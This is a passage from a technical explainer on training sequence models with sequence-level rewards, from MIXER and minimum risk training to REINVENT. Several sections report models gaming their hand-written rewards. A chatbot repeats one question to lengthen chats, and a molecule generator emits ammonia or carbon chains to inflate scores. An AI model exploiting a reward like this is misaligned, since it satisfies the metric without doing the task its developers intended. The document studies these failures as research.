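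An earlier remedy, called scheduled sampling or Data as Demonstrator (DAD), kept the word-level loss but sometimes replaced the true previous word with the model's own prediction during training. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can train the model to repeat words. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the fifth word of the reference is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. A reward for the finished sentence avoids this because it doesn't tie each word to a position.

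### The policy gradient

The expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest. BLEU counts matching word sequences, so one can't differentiate it with respect to the words. Fortunately, that isn't necessary. The reward for a given output is a fixed number, and only the output's probability depends on $\theta$:

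$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, so one can replace $\nabla P$ with $P\, \nabla \log P$. The sum then becomes an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

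The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses sampling to estimate how to raise the average score. The model writes an output, a program gives it a score $r$, and training moves the parameters along $r\, \nabla \log P_\theta$, where $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that output. The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same score multiplies every token's gradient, even if only one token caused a low score.

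Estimates from single samples are very noisy. Suppose bad outputs score 100 and good ones 101. Each update then strongly raises the probability of whatever the model happened to write, and the difference between good and bad emerges only after a great many samples. Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, removes most of this noise. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show why this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled output:

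$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla P_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The likelihood gradient has almost the same form:

$$\text{likelihood: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \qquad \text{reward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

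Likelihood training uses sequences from the data, each with a weight of 1, while the policy gradient uses sequences sampled from the model and weights each by its reward minus the baseline. An output that scores below the baseline has a negative weight, so its probability tends to fall.

In the weekend example, the perfect likelihood model already matches the data, so its likelihood gradient averages zero. When only specific replies earned a reward of 1, its average reward was 0.7. With 0.7 as the baseline, the policy gradient weights each sampled "Not much." by −0.7 and each sampled specific reply by +0.3, which moves probability from the dull reply to the specific ones.

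The policy gradient can't reinforce a good reply that the model never samples, whereas likelihood training can teach any reply that someone wrote down.

### MIXER

This drawback is severe at the start of training. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences. A model with random parameters produces strings that share almost nothing with the reference, so nearly all of them get about the same score and the updates contain no useful information. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. Likelihood training narrows the search. Ranzato and colleagues estimate that a good language model chooses among roughly 50 words at each step, compared with roughly 10,000 for a random one.

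Their own method, MIXER, therefore starts with likelihood training and introduces the reward gradually:

1. Train on likelihood alone for 20 to 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep the likelihood loss for all but the last two or three words of each sequence. The model writes those words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the reward for the complete sequence.
3. Hand over another two or three words every five passes, until the reward covers the whole sequence.

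The baseline comes from a simple linear predictor, which estimates the final reward at each word from the network's internal state. The models were small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

The table gives each model's scores when it always picks the most probable next word. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the two-word sequences in a reference text also appear in the output.

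| Task and metric | Likelihood | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The DAD column helps separate the two complaints, because DAD trains on the model's own words but uses no reward. In translation, DAD gained 2.4 points to MIXER's 3.0, so exposure to the model's own words may account for most of MIXER's gain there. In summarisation, DAD did worse than likelihood training, so MIXER's gain probably came from the reward. On two of the three tasks, MIXER without beam search still scored higher than the likelihood-trained model with it, so better decoding alone could not match MIXER's gains there.

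Each metric improved most when it was the reward. In summarisation, training on ROUGE-2 gave a ROUGE-2 score of 16.22 and a BLEU score of 5.80, while training on BLEU gave 15.1 and 9.32. The likelihood-trained model had a BLEU score of 8.16, so rewarding ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU, even though both metrics measure overlap with the reference. Such results raised the question of whether readers would notice the gains, and later studies of metric training examined it.

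### Minimum risk training

Many later methods kept the basic recipe but changed the baseline or the source of the sequences. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, draw up to 100 candidate translations from the model for each source sentence and add the human reference $y^*$. They then minimise the expected loss, or risk, over this set $S(x)$:

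$$\tilde{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S(x)} Q(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a loss such as the negative BLEU score of the candidate. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 10% and 20% lowers the risk to −0.83. The gradient of $\tilde{R}$ weights each candidate by the difference between its loss and the average loss of the set, so the average serves as a baseline. GRPO, a 2024 method for training reasoning models, also compares each sample with the others in its group.

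The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the model's probabilities affect each candidate's weight. The best value was 0.005, and a value of 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically. At 0.005, a candidate a thousand times as probable as another gets only 3.5% more weight. The method therefore weighted the sampled candidates almost equally, and its objective differed noticeably from the true expected reward.

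Minimum risk training, applied to a likelihood-trained model, raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points for Chinese to English, 1.4 for English to French and 1.6 for English to German. Shen and colleagues suspect that the Chinese gain was larger partly because those test sentences had four reference translations each. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese to English translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the translation from minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and the one from likelihood training in about 23%. The test was small, but it suggests that readers could notice some of the improvement.

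The reward and the metric matched less closely here than in MIXER. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better. Training on TER reduced it from 60.85 to 53.83, but training on BLEU reduced it slightly more, to 53.48. Shen and colleagues note that they computed the losses per sentence but the final metrics over the whole test set, which could explain the difference.

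### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues replaced MIXER's learned baseline with the model's own performance in use. For each image, the model writes one caption $y$ by random sampling and another, $\hat{y}$, by taking the most probable word at every step. The update follows

$$\big(r(y) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

so a sampled caption becomes more probable only if it beats the caption that the system would have given a user. This needs no separate network to predict rewards, only one more caption per image.

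The reward was CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human captions of the same image. Likelihood training with greedy decoding scored 90.9, MIXER 104.9 and self-critical training 106.3. With a stronger captioning model, REINFORCE scored 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one. The choice of baseline therefore made much less difference than using a reward at all.

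Rennie and colleagues found that MIXER's gradual schedule was unnecessary for captioning. They still began with a likelihood-trained model, but training without the schedule was faster and gave equal or better results.

Reward training also changed the model's most probable outputs. Beam search had raised the likelihood-trained model's score from 90.9 to 94.0, but it did not improve the self-critical model's score. In the likelihood-trained translation systems of the previous section, the most probable output was often bad, and the systems relied on beam search failing to find it. Self-critical training addresses this problem directly by raising the probability of captions that score higher than the greedy choice.

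### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

A reward doesn't have to come with a policy gradient. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, object that likelihood training treats every output other than the reference as equally wrong, whether it is a near miss or nonsense. They turn the reward into a target distribution around the reference $y^*$:

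$$q(y \mid y^*) = \frac{\exp\{r(y, y^*)/\tau\}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much probability goes to outputs other than the best-scoring one. The model then trains on samples from $q$ with the ordinary likelihood loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_y q(y \mid y^*) \log P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the reference and the loss becomes the usual one.

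This method and reward training aim at the same target from opposite directions. Writing out the KL divergence from the model to $q$ gives

$$\tau\, D(P_\theta \,\|\, q) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[r(y,y^*)\big] - \tau H(P_\theta) + \text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's outputs. Minimising this maximises expected reward plus a bonus for variety. Reward-augmented likelihood minimises $D(q \,\|\, P_\theta)$ instead. When the model can't match $q$ exactly, training on $q$ therefore favours covering all the good outputs, while training on reward favours avoiding the bad ones.

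The practical advantage is that $q$ doesn't change during training, so a program can sample from it without running the model, and training can start from random parameters. In the experiments, the reward was minus the number of edits separating an output from the reference, so each training target was the reference with some random errors in it. The error rate on a speech recognition test fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, but English to French translation improved by only 0.4 BLEU. The best speech results came with so much noise that the model rarely saw a correct target, which surprised Norouzi and colleagues.

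The model never trains on its own outputs here, so the speech result shows that a reward can help without removing exposure bias. However, the random errors also give the model some practice continuing from flawed prefixes, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward.

### Testing whether errors build up

If exposure bias were serious, a model should write much better after a real passage than after one it wrote itself. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with models trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers gave a model the first 20 words of an article, then a passage from either the article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more words by random sampling, and the researchers compared the quality and variety of the two sets of continuations.

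Real passages improved the automatic scores by only about 1% compared with the model's passages. If errors built up, this gap should have widened as the passages got longer, but it stayed about the same from 20 to 60 words. Human raters found a similarly small difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at 3.61 after real 60-word passages and 3.59 after the model's. The difference was slightly larger for how well the continuation fitted the passage (3.93 against 3.80), but a flawed passage is also harder to fit.

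He and colleagues then replaced 30% of the words in the real passages with random ones. This lowered the scores by about 10%, so the test could detect harm from bad prefixes. The harm faded as the model generated more text, which they called self-recovery. In terms of the earlier example, their models were much closer to one bad token per hundred than to 37.

This test has limits. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a model that ignores its context entirely would pass easily, because no prefix can harm it. The passages were also short by 2026 standards, and the result applies only to random sampling. Errors clearly build up in the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found under greedy choice, since each repetition raises the probability of the next.

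Unfamiliar inputs are another exception. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German to English systems on medical texts and tested them on other medical texts, legal and computing texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Hallucinations, meaning fluent sentences unrelated to the source, made up 1% to 2% of the translations of medical texts and 33% to 35% of the rest. For example, a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth was translated as "Do not drive or use machines."

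They traced this to the model's reliance on its own preceding words. For unfamiliar sources, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of the correct translation and of an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equal, so a translation that started wrongly incurred little penalty for continuing as an unrelated medical sentence.

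Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar subjects from 35% to 29% for one baseline and from 33% to 26% for another, but barely changed BLEU on medical texts. Hallucinations became more common with wider beams, which are more likely to keep a translation with a wrong opening until its later words bring its score level with the others. For the stronger baseline, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50. After minimum risk training, it rose from 24% to 32%.

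Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias contributes to hallucinations. The evidence is reasonable but indirect, because minimum risk training also changes the objective, and rewarding overlap with a reference could by itself make a model rely more on the source. Most of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training.

### What theory says about length

The fear of compounding errors has a formal counterpart in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Text generation fits this description if the expert is the source of the training text and each action is a token. Suppose there are $n$ training sequences of length $T$, the total reward for a sequence is at most $R$, and the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of possible models. The older analysis bounds the reward that the learner loses compared with the expert by roughly

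$$\frac{R\,T \log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The bound is based on the average error per step and the assumption that an error at any of the $T$ steps could eliminate the whole reward $R$. If the reward also grows with length, so that $R = T$, the bound grows with the square of the length.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic for the loss that language models use. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove a bound of roughly

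$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

in which the length no longer appears. The logarithmic losses of the separate tokens add up to the loss of the whole sequence, as in the chain rule. The analysis can therefore bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence, and such a departure costs at most $R$. With enough data, a constant slip rate of 1% per token is then impossible for very long sequences, because it would make a departure almost certain.

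The result assumes that the total reward does not grow with length, as when a proof earns 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. It also assumes that the same parameters are used at every position, as in language models, and that the learner can represent the expert, a condition called realisability. If the total reward does grow with length, the bound for a consistent expert grows in proportion to length, and no longer with its square.

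People can continue the same text in many ways, so they are not consistent experts in this sense. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed can still grow with the square of the length if the total reward grows with length. It grows only in proportion to length under a condition similar to self-recovery, where a single wrong action reduces the total reward by a limited amount if the expert takes over afterwards. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Their small language experiments mostly showed the same pattern, but less clearly.

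Realisability, the assumption that some available model matches the source exactly, is the weakest assumption for real language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when it fails, next-token training does produce outputs that get worse with length. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, though less formally, that perfect likelihood training would remove compounding errors, but every real model retains some error, and training on real prefixes doesn't correct how that error spreads. They cite measurements by Braverman and colleagues from 2019, in which a model's uncertainty about the next token kept growing as it generated text, whereas a perfect model's would have stayed level.

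### Training on the model's own outputs without a task reward

Energy-based fine-tuning tries to correct this drift without a metric, a human judgement or a test of correctness. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, describe the method in full. A frozen copy of the starting model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its features, which reflect its content and style. Training then makes the average features of the model's continuations match those of real ones:

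$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\phi(c,\hat{y})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\phi(c,y)\big] \Big\|^2,$$

where $c$ is a prefix from real text and $\phi$ gives the features. For each prefix the model writes $n$ continuations of only eight tokens, and a policy gradient updates it with the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(c,\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(c,y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \phi(c,\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(c,\hat{y}_k).$$

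The first term raises the reward when a continuation resembles the real one, and the second lowers the reward when the continuation resembles the model's other continuations. If the model keeps repeating one good continuation, the second term cancels much of the reward from the first. The experiments used rescaled features, and some runs also included the ordinary likelihood loss.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming questions with reference solutions. In the comparison, reinforcement learning rewards the model for passing unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output.

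| Training | Greedy answer correct | At least one of 16 samples correct | Loss on unseen reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning did slightly better than the test reward here without running any tests during training. But the test reward did better on single random samples when it followed a round of supervised fine-tuning, with 52.9% correct against 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning. On raw code without questions or tests, where a test reward is impossible, 52.4% of single random samples were correct after energy-based fine-tuning, against 46.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

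These results are limited evidence about exposure bias. The last column measures a model's loss when it predicts real text from real prefixes, where exposure bias plays no part. The new method still beat supervised fine-tuning, which minimises this loss directly, even in runs without the likelihood term. Some of the benefit must therefore have another cause, perhaps that matching features reduces overfitting to the exact wording of the references. Jelassi and colleagues explain that their loss approximates the likelihood loss when the model is close to the data. That explains why the last column improved, but not obviously why it improved more than it did with supervised fine-tuning.

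However, the advantage in feature matching grew for continuations far longer than the eight tokens used in training, as expected if the method reduced drift. Jelassi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each update takes longer than in supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate text.

Energy-based fine-tuning can't help when the data differ from what the developer wants. Suppose the features in the weekend example record only which reply the model gave. The expected reward for a reply is then twice the difference between its share of the data and its share of the model's outputs. If the model already matches the data, the expected reward is zero for every reply, so "Not much." stays at 30%.

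## Rewards written by developers for dialogue, music and molecules, 2016 to 2017

BLEU and CIDEr compare a model's output with human references. A good fifth turn in a conversation depends on the four before it, and no human reference exists for a conversation that the model has partly written. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) therefore wrote formulas for what they thought makes a conversation go well and trained a chatbot on them with a policy gradient. At about the same time, other researchers wrote rewards for melodies and molecules. Training raised most of the rewarded scores in all three fields, but sometimes produced unwanted outputs.

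### Two chatbots talking to each other

The mutual-information rule of 2015 had made single replies more specific, but conversations still stalled quickly. Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot that used this rule talk to each other. In one conversation, the chatbots reached "See you later" on the third turn and repeated it from then on. Each "See you later" was a sensible answer to the line before it, and nothing in the training discouraged replies that left the other speaker with nothing to say.

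In the new method, an action is a whole reply $y$, which the model writes after seeing the two previous turns, $x$. The reward has three parts, and two of them use a frozen likelihood-trained model, $P_{\text{lik}}$, which stays the same while the chatbot trains. The reward for ease of answering is high if a dull response is unlikely to come next:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s}\log P_{\text{lik}}(s \mid y).$$

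$S$ is a hand-made list of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in response $s$. A three-token response contributes 0.40 to the average if the frozen model gives it a 30% chance of following $y$, and 1.54 if the chance is 1%.

The reward for new information discourages speakers from repeating themselves:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{y'}, h_y).$$

Here $y'$ is the same speaker's previous turn, and $h$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a turn. The reward is 0.11 when the cosine similarity between the two turns is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

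A chatbot could score well on both of these with ungrammatical or irrelevant replies, so the reward for coherence uses mutual information:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_y}\log P_{\text{lik}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log P_{\text{back}}(q \mid y),$$

where $q$ is the other speaker's last turn and $P_{\text{back}}$ is a model that guesses it from the reply. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

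Training had three stages:

1. Train a model on likelihood, using about 80 million examples from film subtitles.
2. Continue with a policy gradient and mutual information as the only reward, phased in gradually as in MIXER.
3. Give an opening line to one copy of the model, let two copies talk, and train on the full reward. The conversations start at two turns and grow to five.

Li and colleagues added the second stage because a likelihood-trained chatbot would have given too many dull replies in the simulations. They also kept only the 800,000 opening lines, out of 10 million, that were least likely to prompt "I don't know what you are talking about".

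In the last stage, the update for a conversation with replies $y_1, \dots, y_T$ follows

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{T} r(y_j)\Big) \sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Training weights every reply by the reward for the whole conversation, so a question with a low reward of its own becomes more probable if good turns follow it. This method takes a lot of computation because the model generates five candidate replies at each step, which makes 3,125 possible conversations after five turns.

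The table compares the result with the likelihood-trained model and the mutual-information model on 1,000 opening lines. Variety is again the number of distinct words or word pairs per generated word.

| | Likelihood | Mutual information | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns in a simulated conversation | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Variety of single words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

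Human judges compared the last two models. On 500 single replies, they preferred the reward-trained model in 40% of cases and the mutual-information model in 36%, a very small difference. They found the reward-trained model's replies easier to answer (52% to 23%). On 200 five-turn conversations, they preferred the reward-trained model by 72% to 12%. The larger advantage over several turns is what one would hope for from a reward for conversations. Much of this advantage seems to come from replies that include questions. When asked "How old are you?", the mutual-information model produced "I'm 16" and the reward-trained model produced "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

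### Doubts about the longer conversations

The increase from 3.40 to 4.48 turns is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues counted a conversation as over when a speaker produced one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The reward for ease of answering also uses a list of eight dull phrases, and the reward for new information penalises the same kind of repetition. The increase therefore mostly shows that training reduced the behaviour that the rewards penalise. The variety scores are also doubtful. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) tried the same measure on their own chatbots in *Dialogue Generation*, found that it disagreed with human judgements, and left it out.

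The human judgements are better evidence, because the judges had no list of phrases. However, the judges only read conversations between two copies of the same model, and these were as long as the longest conversations in training. It is also unclear how much the simulated conversations contributed, because the reward-trained model had also gone through mutual-information training, and no experiment separated their effects. At least for the sample dialogues and variety scores, the mutual-information model it was compared with was the older method, which only reranks candidates.

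Some conversations still went in circles, because the penalty for repetition compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker and so misses longer cycles. In one example, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The model also sometimes changed to a less relevant topic, which Li and colleagues describe as a trade-off between relevance and repetition. Their formula helps explain this, because $r_2$ grows without limit as a turn becomes less similar to the speaker's previous one, and only the coherence reward counteracts this. They said the fundamental problem is that no hand-written reward can cover everything crucial to a good conversation, and that the reward should ideally come from people.

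In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on live users. They trained chatbots in simulated conversations using five rewards: for positive sentiment, asking questions, staying close to the user's last message, avoiding repetition and avoiding toxic language. Crowdworkers then chatted with each chatbot for as long as they liked and rated it on four scales, for a maximum total score of 28.

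When the only reward was for asking questions, plain REINFORCE produced a chatbot that kept repeating one question. Its total score of 9.80 was the lowest of the ten chatbots trained on a single reward, but users had longer chats with it than with any of the others. Conversation length, the main automatic measure of success in 2016, can therefore be misleading.

With all five rewards combined, which Saleh and colleagues expected to be harder to exploit, REINFORCE scored 13.84, slightly below the likelihood-trained model it started from (14.27). Another version scored 14.49, slightly above the starting model. It applied the policy gradient both to the words and to an internal summary of the reply that the model forms before choosing any words. With only the reward for questions, this version scored 14.14 and did not keep repeating one question, so whether a model exploits a reward depends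 on the training method as well as the reward formula.

### Rules of music theory

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) assumed in *Sequence Tutor* that their reward was incomplete. They wanted it to correct particular faults in a likelihood-trained model and keep everything else the model had learned from data.

The model was a small recurrent network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs. It predicted the next note of a real melody with 92% accuracy but composed badly, with 63.3% of its generated notes falling in excessively repeated stretches. The reward came from rules in a composition textbook. Melodies earned points for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps, using and repeating short motifs, and having a single highest and a single lowest note. A melody lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note but earned only 3 for a single highest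 or lowest note.

To keep the model close to the data, Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the likelihood-trained model and maximised

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - D(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{lik}}).$$

The second term is a KL penalty like those developers later used for language models. A smaller $c$ gives the rules more influence. Jaques and colleagues tried several values and presented results for $c = 0.5$ because those melodies sounded best to them.

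They trained three versions with variants of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each possible next note. The table shows two of them, Ψ-learning and G-learning. The third did about as well as Ψ-learning.

| | Likelihood | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
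| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

The heavily punished fault almost disappeared. Unique highest notes became rarer even though the reward favoured them, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to that reward being small. In 192 comparisons by crowdworkers, all three versions did significantly better than the likelihood-trained model, and G-learning did worse than the other two.

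Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the rules alone, without the frozen copy. The likelihood-trained model assigned that model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what random choices among the 38 possible actions would get. The rules-only model had therefore kept almost nothing it had learned from the data. Listeners did not hear this model, so the study shows that they liked the rules, but it does not show whether the KL penalty made the melodies more pleasing.

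### Molecules made of nothing but carbon

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which C stands for a carbon atom and N for a nitrogen atom. Jaques and colleagues trained a sequence model on SMILES text and found that only 30.3% of its outputs described valid molecules. They then applied Sequence Tutor with a reward for validity, ease of synthesis, a high logP (a measure of how much better a substance dissolves in oil than in water) and resemblance to known drugs, as measured by a standard score.

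The model soon exploited this reward by repeatedly producing the single letter "N", which is ammonia, or long chains of "CCCCC" with an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues then penalized outputs that were shorter, or had more carbon atoms in a row, than any molecule in the training data. With these penalties, 35.8% of outputs were valid and the average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21. But the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward, because the model still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon.

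Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a method that would not need such patches. They trained a model on 1.5 million molecules from a public database, after which 94% of its outputs were valid. They then defined a target for the log-probability of each molecule,

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(y) = \log P_{\text{lik}}(y) + \sigma S(y),$$

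where $S(y)$ is a score between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ sets its influence. For each molecule $y$ that the model generates, training reduces the squared difference

$$\big[\log P_{\text{target}}(y) - \log P_\theta(y)\big]^2.$$

They tested the method on the simple goal of generating molecules without sulphur. A valid molecule scored 1 if it contained no sulphur and −1 if it did, and an invalid output scored 0. They compared the method with two versions of REINFORCE, one using the score alone and the other using the score plus the output's log-probability under the starting model.

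| | Without sulphur | Average molecular weight | Average number of rotatable bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-trained model | 66% | 371 | 5.4 |
| Target log-probability | 98% | 367 | 5.4 |
| REINFORCE, score alone | 98% | 585 | 30.0 |
| REINFORCE, score plus log-probability | 92% | 232 | 2.8 |

With the score alone, the model mostly generated long carbon chains, which never contain sulphur. Using the target log-probability removed almost all the sulphur and otherwise changed the molecules little. With $\sigma = 2$, the target multiplies the odds that a molecule is sulphur-free by $e^4$, or about 55. This should raise the share of sulphur-free molecules from 66% to about 99%, close to the measured 98%. The target boosts all sulphur-free molecules by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change.

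The method in the last row uses the same components but produces tiny molecules. Olivecrona and colleagues explain that REINFORCE trains the model towards the single output with the highest reward. If the reward is the score plus the log-probability, that output is the mode of the target distribution. Short molecules maximise this reward for the same reason that empty translations maximise probability in exact search. Training the model to match the target distribution avoids this, because the model then samples from that distribution. The KL penalty in Sequence Tutor also favours a distribution rather than a single best output.

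The distinction also matters for the 2016 chatbot. Jaques and colleagues criticise its training for overwriting the likelihood-trained model. The training did not discard that model completely, because the coherence reward includes each reply's log-probability under a frozen likelihood-trained model. But the log-probability is only one part of the reward being maximised, as in the last row of the table, and nothing in the objective keeps the replies varied.

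### Finding a molecule the model almost never writes

A policy gradient can't reinforce outputs the model never samples, but a graded score can lead a model to very rare ones. Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, after removing the drug and 1,804 similar molecules from the training data. The starting model gave celecoxib a probability of about one in 220 million (a log-probability of −19.2). With reward training, the model generated it within 400 updates of 128 molecules each, or about 51,000 samples. Partly similar molecules earned partial rewards, so the model could approach the drug in steps. If only an exact match had earned a reward, the model would almost certainly not have found it.

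After 1,000 updates, about a third of the outputs were celecoxib and another third were a close relative that lacks one methyl group. The relative is less similar to the drug, but the starting model gives it a higher log-probability (−15.2), so with $\sigma = 15$ the two molecules have nearly equal target log-probabilities, about −4.2 for celecoxib and −4.1 for its relative.

A more realistic task was to design molecules that act on a dopamine receptor, a common target for psychiatric drugs. The score came from a classifier trained on known active and inactive molecules. In the stricter test, which removed all known active molecules from the generator's training data, reward training raised the share of generated molecules predicted to be active from 2% to 96%. However, the same classifier made these predictions and supplied the reward. Stronger evidence comes from active molecules that neither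 the generator nor the classifier had seen in training. The starting model generated 0.3% of these, and the reward-trained model generated 7%. Laboratory experiments had already confirmed that these molecules are active, so reward training led the model to at least some real successes.

### What a developer has to supply

Olivecrona and colleagues used only one goal at a time and left combinations of goals to later work. Their program, REINVENT, has since become a standard tool. *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* (Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca uses it in most of its drug discovery programmes and that several published studies have validated it in laboratory experiments.

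With several goals, someone has to decide how much each of them counts. Li and colleagues added theirs up with fixed weights, so a high score on one goal could make up for failure on another. The parts were also on different scales, so a weight of 0.25 did not mean a quarter of the influence. REINVENT first converts each score $s_i$ to a number between 0 and 1 and usually combines them in a weighted geometric mean, which Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, write as

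$$\prod_i s_i(y)^{\,w_i / \sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose one molecule binds perfectly to its target (a score of 1) but is impossible to make (a score of 0), and another scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, an ordinary average gives both molecules 0.5, while the geometric mean gives the first 0 and the second 0.5. Klähn and colleagues say that using the geometric mean keeps training from pursuing only some of the goals. Developers still have to choose the weights by judgement, much as Jaques and colleagues picked the value of $c$ by ear.

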